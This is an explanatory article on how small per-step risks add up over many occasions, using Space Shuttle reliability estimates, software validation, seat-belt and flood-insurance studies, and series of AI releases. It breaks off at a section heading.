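# How individually acceptable risks add up to a large chance of catastrophe

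## What is cumulative risk, and how is it calculated?

Cumulative risk is the chance that a harmful event happens at least once over a series of occasions, such as flights, years of running a nuclear reactor, or releases of new artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People usually decide about these occasions one at a time and weigh the chance of disaster on the next one. That chance can be small even when the chance of disaster somewhere in the series is large. For example, taking a 1 percent risk of disaster 100 times gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster.

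Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight have used this arithmetic for decades. It also applies to how long humanity can expect to survive if every year carries some chance of a global catastrophe, and to whether the total risk from a long series of AI releases is tolerable when the risk from each one is.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Calculations of cumulative risk use "risk" to mean probability.

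### The formula

The calculation starts from the *probability per step*, p, the chance that the event happens on one occasion. *Exposure* is how many times or for how long someone runs the risk, measured in, for example, flights, flight hours, reactor-years or releases. It is written n when it is a number of steps. The result is the *cumulative probability*, P, the chance that the event happens at least once in n steps.

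The *hazard rate* is the chance of the event in the next step or year, given that it has not happened yet. In Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-shot revolver, the hazard rate is 1 in 6 on every pull if the players spin the cylinder each time. If they spin it only at the start, each empty chamber leaves fewer places the bullet could be, so the hazard rate rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 4, and reaches certainty on the sixth pull if the first five chambers were empty.

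It is easiest to work out P by way of its opposite, the chance that the event never happens. One step passes safely with probability 1 − p. Of all the series that survive the first step, a fraction 1 − p also survive the next, so two steps pass safely with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n steps the chance of having survived every one is (1 − p)^n. Whatever remains is the chance that the event happened at least once:

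P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

This assumes that p is constant and that the steps are independent, which is often not true of real series. If p changes from step to step, the same reasoning applies, but one multiplies together the chances of surviving each step instead of raising a single chance to a power.

Many people would simply multiply, and say that a hundred steps at 0.1 percent make 10 percent. That is nearly right, but the shortcut fails as the total grows:

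| Probability per step | Steps | n × p | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

The shortcut overstates the risk because it double counts. The product n × p is the average number of events in a series, so a series with two events counts twice, even though it is only one series in which something went wrong. When n × p is small, double events are rare and the error is roughly half the square of n × p. If n × p is 10 percent, the error is about half a percentage point. For 200 steps with a 1 percent risk each, the shortcut gives 200 percent, which is impossible for a probability, while the formula gives 87 percent.

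When p is small, the cumulative risk depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of steps, which is why the last two rows of the table match. Cutting the risk of each step tenfold leaves the cumulative risk almost unchanged if the number of steps also grows tenfold. The chance of at least one event therefore reaches 50 percent after about 0.69/p steps, or 69 steps when p is 1 percent.

### The Space Shuttle

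NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two orbiters with their crews: Challenger in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003, on the 113th. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that managers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

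Both figures are small for a single flight, but over 135 flights the managers' figure gives a cumulative probability of at least one loss of about 0.1 percent, and the engineers' figure gives 74 percent. Two losses are unremarkable under the engineers' figure, which gives about a 39 percent chance of losing two or more vehicles, compared with about one in a million under the managers' figure.

Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. That is about 110,000 flights, so n × p is 1.1 and the chance of at least one loss is about 67 percent. The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident could hardly have settled the dispute. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 risk per flight would complete 24 flights without a loss 79 percent of the time, and one with a 1 in 100,000 risk would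 almost always do so, so the record was only slight evidence for the lower figure.

The history of other rockets provided better evidence. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. That count included early errors in new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle carried two such boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure on each flight. Feynman concluded that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent".

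The formula applies to the parts of a machine as well as to its flights. *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, in the Los Angeles Times, used a reported count of 1,232 parts in the orbiter Discovery, any one of which could cause a mission to fail if it broke. If each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking, the chance that at least one does is 1.22 percent per flight. That is close to the engineers' estimate for the whole Shuttle, even though each part is as safe as the managers believed the whole Shuttle to be. For the whole vehicle's risk to be 1 in 100,000, each part would have to fail, on average, only once in about 123 million flights.

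After flights resumed, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, did the same calculation for future flights. *Round Trip to Orbit* (1989) put the Shuttle's reliability between 97 and 99 percent. At 98 percent, the agency warned, there was a 50-50 chance of losing an orbiter within 34 flights (0.98 to the power 34 is 0.503), or in just over three years at 11 flights a year. The result is sensitive to the assumed reliability, because the chance of a loss reaches 50 percent after 23 flights at 97 percent reliability, but only after 69 at 99 percent. NASA would have four orbiters once Challenger's replacement joined the fleet. At 98 percent reliability, the agency calculated, the chance of still having all four was 28 percent when assembly of the planned space station began, and 12 percent by the end of the first phase of assembly, 42 flights later.

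NASA was more hopeful, putting the odds of losing another Shuttle on any one flight between 1 in 80 and 1 in 800, according to a wire report in the Los Angeles Times, *Building Another Space Shuttle Favored in Congressional Report* (1989). Over 34 flights, those odds give a 4 to 35 percent chance of at least one loss. NASA actually flew 87 times in a row without a loss between the two accidents. The chance of such a run is about 17 percent for a vehicle with 98 percent reliability and about 42 percent for one with 99 percent reliability, so the record is weak evidence for the safer end of NASA's range.

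*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists several more formal attempts to estimate the risk. In 1982 the firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgment to estimate it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax of the firm SERA made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. Limited analyses in 1995 and 1998 gave 1 in 131 and 1 in 234. The fullest assessments came after Columbia. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, combined the chances of many separate ways to lose the vehicle and reached a mean of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The table applies each estimate to all 135 flights, assuming the risk never changed.

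| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, in Feynman | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Wiggins, 1982, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3% |
| Wiggins, 1982, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| Limited analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 44% |
| Limited analysis, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 64% |
| Engineers, in Feynman | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 80% |
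| Office of Technology Assessment, middle value | 1 in 50 | 93% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 98% |

Hamlin and colleagues noted that their result of 1 in 85, which describes the Shuttle of 2009, fits the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The match is weaker than it looks because the record averages over almost three decades in which the vehicle changed a great deal.

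*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the later risk model to estimate the shuttle's risk at earlier points. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell mainly in steps, after the accidents had exposed its main sources, and the total reduction was almost tenfold. Benjamin and colleagues give the reconstructed risk of the first flight as 1 in 12. Florida Today, quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), reported somewhat worse odds from a NASA study: 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16.

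The formula offers a check on these startling numbers. The chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 7 percent with the newspaper's figures, and about 12 percent with a steady risk of 1 in 12 per flight. NASA did complete them, so either the programme was lucky, or the risk estimates, reconstructed by analysts who knew how both accidents had happened, are somewhat too high, or both.

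The reconstruction also shows that the risk rose as well as fell over time. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut it by about 40 percent. It later jumped by about 80 percent because NASA, following a workplace-safety directive, had stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, and more debris began to strike the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35 percent.

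According to Benjamin and colleagues, a detailed assessment just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk about five times too low. Suppose the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 10 on each flight and analysts had reported 1 in 50. Over 25 flights, they would have expected a 40 percent chance of at least one loss, when the true chance was 93 percent.

*Absolute risk* is the total probability that a system or activity will cause a given harm. *Marginal risk* is how much one system or decision changes the risk compared with a stated baseline. If each Shuttle flight had a 1 in 100 chance of being lost, a 136th flight would have raised the programme's cumulative probability of a loss from 74.3 to only 74.5 percent, although its crew would have faced the same 1 in 100 risk as every earlier crew.

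### Repeated chances and accumulated harm

In the formula, each step either causes the catastrophe or leaves things as they were. Machines and societies can also fail because damage builds up from one step to the next. The Shuttle faced both dangers, and the Office of Technology Assessment mentioned them together when it warned that frequent launches create "a growing cumulative risk of accidents or 'wear out'". Every launch was another chance of an accident, and it also put more running time on engines whose turbine blades, as Feynman described, tended to crack with use.

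Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction about AI and existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh cites, also treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than several events whose harms add up. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, lesser harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs weaken institutions, markets and public trust over time, until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which society does not recover.

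Cumulative probability concerns repeated chances of one sudden catastrophe, and ten years of such chances may pass without doing any damage. Accumulative risk, despite the similar name, involves damage that builds up even if no collapse follows, so estimating it requires knowing how much damage a society has taken and how much more it can bear. This damage can also raise the hazard rate used to calculate cumulative probability, because a society weakened by earlier harms is more likely to succumb to the next shock, just as an engine with cracked blades is more likely to fail on its next flight.

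## When do small risks add up, and when do they not?

The formula for cumulative probability assumes that the steps are independent and that each carries the same known chance of catastrophe. Few real series meet those conditions. Depending on how a series departs from them, the true probability can be far below the formula's answer or well above it.

### Shared causes

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the *union bound*. It holds however the events are related, because adding the probabilities counts any overlap more than once, which can only make the sum too large. The chance of at least one event is also never smaller than the chance of the most likely single event. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is therefore between 1 percent and 100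 percent, depending on how the failures are related.

If 100 steps each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the total chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. If all 100 steps instead rely on one safeguard, which has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that would make every step fail, then they either all fail or all hold, and the total is 1 percent. The total is 100 percent for a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet that is spun only at the start and then fired 100 times. Before the first pull, each pull has a 1 percent chance of firing the bullet, but one of them must fire it.

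Most series mix shared and separate causes. If half of each step's 1 percent risk comes from a shared flaw and half from a cause specific to that step, the total risk over 100 steps is about 40 percent. If nine-tenths of the risk is shared, the total is still about 10 percent, or ten times the risk of a single step. The shared part counts only once, but the separate part counts again at every step, so even a small separate part eventually makes up most of the total risk in a long series.

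When harm occurs only if every safeguard fails at once, shared causes make it more likely. Two safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time will fail together once in 10,000 occasions if they are independent, but once in 100 if they have exactly the same weakness. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could cover for another's errors. This made the software more reliable, but much less so than if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes. Some inputs were also harder than others, so if one version failed on an input, the next was more likely to fail on it too.

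The union bound is useful because it holds no matter how the risks are related. Someone who wants to keep the total risk of 100 steps to at most 1 percent can limit the risk of each step to 0.01 percent.

### An unknown rate

Nobody knows the true chance of catastrophe for a new kind of aircraft or AI system. A Bayesian therefore spreads belief over many possible rates of catastrophe. The spread of belief before any evidence comes in is called a *prior*. Each new piece of evidence shifts belief towards the rates that would have made it likely.

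The Beta distribution is a common prior for an unknown probability. Its two parameters work like counts of imaginary past catastrophes and safe steps, so Beta(1, 99) roughly represents the beliefs of someone who has seen one catastrophe and 99 safe steps. Its average rate is 1 in 100, but it puts half its probability on rates below 0.7 percent and about 5 percent on rates above 3 percent.

An urn with one black ball and 99 white ones gives exactly the same forecasts. Drawing the black ball means catastrophe. Each time someone draws a white ball, they put it back and add another white one, which stands for what they have learned from a safe step. The chance of drawing white is 99/100 on the first draw, 100/101 on the second, and 198/199 on the hundredth. The chance of surviving all 100 draws is the product of all 100 fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves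 99/199, or just under 50 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 50 percent, compared with 63 percent for a rate known to be exactly 1 percent.

After 100 safe draws the urn holds 200 balls, one of them black, so the estimated risk of the next step has fallen to 0.5 percent. The estimate fell because the safe steps made the higher rates less plausible, but the activity itself is no safer than before.

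Uncertainty lowers the total here because the same unknown rate applies to every step, making it a kind of shared cause. If the rate is really 5 percent, a series of 100 steps will probably contain several catastrophes, but it still counts as only one series in which something went wrong. The single flawed safeguard is an extreme case, with a 1 percent chance that the rate is 100 percent and a 99 percent chance that it is zero.

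However, doubt often raises the average rate itself. In workshop slides, the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini (2025) supposed that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and that the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else about it then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is among the worse 10 percent.

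That average is the right risk for a new model's first flight, but putting it into the formula would give a 63 percent chance of at least one accident in the first 1,000 flights. The correct answer is about 10 percent, because nearly every bad model would have an accident in that time and hardly any good model would.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, applied the same reasoning to safety claims. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000 uses even if that claim is wrong. The assessor can conclude only that the risk of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Claiming an even lower failure rate with the same 99 percent confidence would barely reduce this limit, because nearly all of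 it comes from the 1 percent chance that the claim is wrong.

Safe operation reduces such doubt, but slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor who is 80 percent confident in an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to bring the worst-case estimate down to 1 in 10,000. Safe use quickly makes very high rates implausible, but a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 uses without an accident more than a third of the time.

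### A changing rate

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) studies how the hazard rate must change over time for the chance of survival to stay above zero forever. If the rate is constant, the chance of survival shrinks towards zero, no matter how small the rate is.

If no single hazard rate reaches 100 percent, there is a positive chance of surviving forever when the sum of all the rates is finite, but catastrophe is eventually certain when the sum grows without limit. This is because, for a small hazard rate h, the chance of survival, 1 − h, is very close to e^(−h). Multiplying such terms means adding their exponents, so the chance of surviving the whole series is close to e raised to minus the sum of the rates.

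If a risk starts at 1 percent and halves each year, the yearly risks (1, 0.5, 0.25 percent and so on) never add up to more than 2 percent. By the union bound, the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is also under 2 percent. Eubanks expressed this in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting rate that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite series. That number is two if the risk halves each year, and about 100 if it falls each year by 1 percent of its previous value.

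A risk can also keep falling forever, but too slowly to keep the sum finite. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, considered risks that are inversely proportional to a power of time. If the risk in period t is 1 percent divided by t, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 percent and so on, and their sum eventually passes any limit. If the 1 percent is instead divided by t raised to any power greater than 1, the sum is finite.

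The table compares several paths that all start at 1 percent.

| How the risk changes | Chance of catastrophe within 100 periods | Chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% of itself each period | 82% | 100% |
| Stays constant | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% of itself each period | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 10% of itself each period | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Is 1% divided by the period number | 5.1% | 100% |
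| Halves each period | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The paths rank differently in the two columns. A risk of 1 percent divided by the period number eventually makes catastrophe certain, but over 100 periods it is safer than a risk that falls by a tenth each period. Even after a million periods, it adds up to only about 13 percent. The finite-sum condition matters for the very long run, and some economic models of humanity's survival depend on it. For a decision about the next few decades, the risk that builds up before the rate gets low matters more.

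Adding backups can make the yearly risk of losing data fall fast enough to leave some chance that the data survive forever. Eubanks imagined storing data on a hard drive with a 50 percent chance of failing each year, then adding another such drive every year and replacing any that fail. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year, which has a probability of 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The data therefore have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that permanent survival is still possible if the number of copies grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

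Both results depend on the copies failing independently. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year of an event that destroys every drive at once, the chance that the data last 1,000 years drops from 29 to about 11 percent, and over longer periods it approaches zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expected such common risks to dominate in practice, and adding copies beyond a certain point does not reduce them.

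### Learning from a clean record

Suppose that n steps have passed without a catastrophe. If the rate is p per step, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians exclude at 95 percent confidence any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate they can't exclude therefore satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so this limit is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

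Thirty safe AI releases rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only catastrophe rates above about 9.5 percent per release (the rule of three gives 10 percent). If the rate were 5 percent, there would be a 21 percent chance of getting through 30 releases safely, and a 79 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger ruled out only rates above about 12 percent per flight.

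However, the upper limit is a poor forecast. A cautious planner might put 9.5 percent into the formula for the next 30 releases and get a 95 percent chance of catastrophe, even though 30 safe releases are not good evidence that catastrophe is nearly certain. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that trying to be conservative can backfire in this way when people use the limits in further calculations. It recommends a prior that reflects what people know, partly because the standard priors for expressing ignorance can give conflicting results.

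The table shows how much the choice of prior matters after 30 safe releases. One prior meant to express ignorance makes every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 or 100 percent.

| Assumption | Risk of the next release | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate equal to the 95% upper limit | 9.5% | 95% |
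| All rates equally likely beforehand | 3.1% | 49% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.6% | 29% |
| Beta(1, 99) prior | 0.8% | 19% |

The record is the same in every row. With so few releases, the forecast depends mostly on what people believed before the first one.

All of these figures also depend on future releases being like past ones. AI developers release new systems because they differ from the old ones, usually by being more capable, and users then give them more to do. Thirty safe releases of weaker systems may therefore be little evidence that the thirty-first is safe. The evidence may be weaker still if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because anyone alive to check the record would find no such catastrophe in it, however high the risk had been.

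Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much an old safety record might count after a modest change. In their example, a self-driving car has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. The car and the roads are the same, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure counted only as much as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving added less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the seasons were comparable. The figure of 120 depends on the numbers they assumed, and they left changes to the car's software for future work.

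The problem is much worse when the acceptable rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini's main example is the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have less than a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

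When testers find and fix a system's faults, the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In data from one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. It took almost 12 times as much total testing to achieve this less than fourfold improvement. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

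A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers have to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure to be confident that it has not. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer who starts with no particular beliefs about the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50-50 chance of running at least as long again. To give a system even odds of running another billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

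Strong prior beliefs can make up for limited testing, but then the testing contributes very little. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours, an observer must have thought this almost as likely before the test. In one example, the observer's estimate rose only from 46 percent to 50 percent.

A developer's past successes do not justify such strong beliefs either. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system will be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 30 successes, the chance of failure is still about 3 percent, and it may be higher if the new system differs from the old ones.

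Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved such extreme reliability, nobody would know until the software had been in use for a very long time. One solution is to design the surrounding system so that safety does not require such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never credited safety software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act.

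Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their argument but said that, contrary to a common reading, they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. Cheaper computers had since made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the software that checks its results could be trusted.

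Self-driving cars have the same problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a type of car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers. The figure follows from the rule of three. An assessor already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would still need 69 million miles without a death.

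Safety is easier to support over a shorter period. Under the formula behind the 50-50 rule, 900 hours of safe operation justify 90 percent confidence in the next 100 hours, but not in the next 10,000. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in a similar way. Test flights cannot establish that a new type of aircraft will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they can justify flying a few of them for six months. If those months are safe, they help to justify another six with a larger fleet.

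Bishop and colleagues turned this practice into a method for deciding how quickly a fleet of self-driving cars can grow. The safe record justifies a certain number of further miles at an accepted level of risk, and a larger fleet uses up those miles sooner. If the fleet grows too fast, the total goes beyond what the evidence supports, even if each car is as safe as before. The method limits exposure while people learn, but it works only if an early failure is survivable. A small trial of something that could cause a global catastrophe does not limit the damage in the same way.

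### Risk as a choice

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, what safeguards they use, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero.

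Amodei is right that people can change the rate. Engineers eventually cut the Shuttle's risk per flight almost tenfold. But a lower rate does not guarantee a low total, since ten times as many AI releases would cancel out a tenfold cut in the risk of each one. The total stays small over a long series only if the rate keeps falling quickly.

Reducing the risk with each generation of AI is harder if the systems are becoming more dangerous. Suppose the risk without safeguards doubles each generation. Each generation's safeguards must then let through half as large a share of that risk as the last generation's just to keep the remaining risk constant, and a quarter as large a share to halve it.

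Many people also make these choices. If 95 percent of releases come from careful developers and carry a 0.01 percent risk, while the other 5 percent carry a 2 percent risk, the average is about 0.11 percent. Over 100 releases, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent, and the careless minority accounts for more than nine-tenths of that risk. Amodei hopes that careful companies will induce others to adopt their practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, and complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

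Amodei does not rely on good safeguards alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay (Amodei, 2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Slowing down lowers the eventual total risk only if people use the extra time to make each release safer, or if they decide to make fewer releases. A hundred releases with a 1 percent risk each carry a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, whether they take ten years or twenty.

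The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the proposed slowdown is anywhere near enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver ought to stop. He had first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 km/h after Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

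The disagreement is partly about whether releasing models more slowly helps developers identify the dangers. If two weeks of safety work between models substantially cuts the risk of the next one, the total risk could remain small. Otherwise, the wait only postpones the same risk. Observing safe releases would take a long time to settle the matter, because ruling out a risk of more than 1 percent per release at 95 percent confidence takes 299 consecutive safe releases, assuming each carries the same risk.

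## Why can every step look acceptable when the whole series is not?

People accept each step of a dangerous series partly because it is easy to treat a very small probability as zero. But someone who perceives every probability correctly can still accept an unacceptable total risk by following a rule that permits each step and sets no limit on the total.

### Seat belts and flood insurance

In the 1970s only a small share of American drivers wore seat belts, although most people knew that belts prevented injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million was fatal and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Each safe trip without a belt reinforces the habit of not wearing one, and nobody can worry about every remote danger. Public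 safety officials see the same risk differently because they consider everyone's trips together. Americans made about 163 billion trips in cars and trucks a year, so one death in 3.5 million trips comes to about 47,000 deaths a year.

Slovic and colleagues had already seen people neglect rare dangers in a game about running a farm. Players could insure against five natural hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so all five had the same average loss of $495. Insurance against any one of them cost $500.

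| Chance of the hazard | Loss | Share of players who insured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The rarest hazard would have cost a player the farm, yet the fewest players insured against it.

The psychologists tested whether a longer view would encourage people to wear seat belts. They randomly assigned 79 people, mostly students, to read the risks of either a single trip or 40,000 trips, which is 50 years of driving at 800 trips a year. The lifetime group read that the risks were about a 1 percent chance of death and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury. In the single-trip group, 10 percent (4 of 41) expected the information to change how often they wore a belt, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. A law requiring belts or air bags was favored by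 54 percent of the single-trip group and 78 percent of the lifetime group.

The gap in expected belt use is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups read different advice as well as different statistics. The single-trip group was told that wearing belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group that it was "quite important", so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap the statistics caused. It also didn't measure whether people actually wore belts. When everyone later saw both arguments, 80 percent found the lifetime one more convincing.

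A seat belt is equally worth wearing whether the risk is counted per trip or over a lifetime. Suppose that buckling up takes five seconds and halves a 1 percent lifetime risk of dying in a crash, and that a driver who dies loses 40 years of life. Over 40,000 trips, buckling up takes about 56 hours and saves, on average, about 1,750 hours of life. On each trip it takes five seconds and saves a little over two and a half minutes. The ratio of time saved to time spent is the same. The lifetime figures can help only because people are less likely to round a risk of 1 percent down to zero than a risk of 1 in 3.5 million.

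Later researchers tried the same approach with floods. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has a 26 percent chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) found that people who read the flood risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read the yearly risk.

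Getting people to pay for protection has proved harder. In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) asked 320 people recruited online to imagine owning a coastal house with a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would do $75,000 of damage, an average loss of $62.50 a month. People who saw only the yearly figure would pay an average of $58.30 a month for insurance. Adding the 26 percent chance of a flood over 30 years had no detectable effect. Offers rose only when participants also saw photographs of flooded coasts and read about recent hurricanes, and then by about $12.50 a month. Nearly nine in ten of those who saw only the yearly figure were already willing to pay something, which may have left little room for improvement.

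Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk communication nudges and flood insurance demand*, also found that stating the cumulative probability had no significant effect on average. It generally raised demand among younger homeowners and those more concerned about climate change, but lowered it among older and less concerned ones. The evidence is mixed, because other experiments, with real money at stake, have found that presenting the risk over a longer period does increase purchases. Bradt also overstates the seat-belt result when he writes that the lifetime figures lead more people to wear belts, since Slovic and colleagues never measured belt use.

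### When acceptable risks do not combine

Risks that are acceptable one by one need not be acceptable together, so better perception would not be enough. Philosophers call a similar problem the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999 percent chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, even though one must.

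The paradox depends on two assumptions. One is that it is reasonable to believe anything that is probable enough. The other is that someone who reasonably believes each of several things can reasonably believe all of them at once. But each added belief brings another small chance of error, and in the paradox a million such beliefs make error certain.

Lottery tickets are a special case because exactly one must win, just as exactly one chamber of the revolver holds the bullet. The *preface paradox*, which D. C. Makinson described in 1965, also arises when the chances are independent. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. If the book makes 1,000 statements, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is only 37 percent.

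If "acceptable" means "below a certain limit", every step can be acceptable even when the whole series is not. For example, under a limit of 1 percent per step, 100 independent steps that each carry a 0.9 percent risk of disaster are all acceptable, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 60 percent.

Someone who weighs the *expected* harm of each step (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) against the expected benefit does not face this conflict. If every step does more good than harm by this measure, so does the whole series. A series with a 60 percent chance of disaster could then be worthwhile, but only if its benefits were large enough to make up for the disaster. People who assess one step at a time can easily underestimate the harm of a catastrophe that ends the series, because they leave out the lost benefits of the later steps.

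In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that if people saw each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would want every choice to maximize expected value. This is appealing when there are many separate gambles, because good and bad luck tend to even out. But if a catastrophe ends the series, no later gambles can offset it.

### The two skiers

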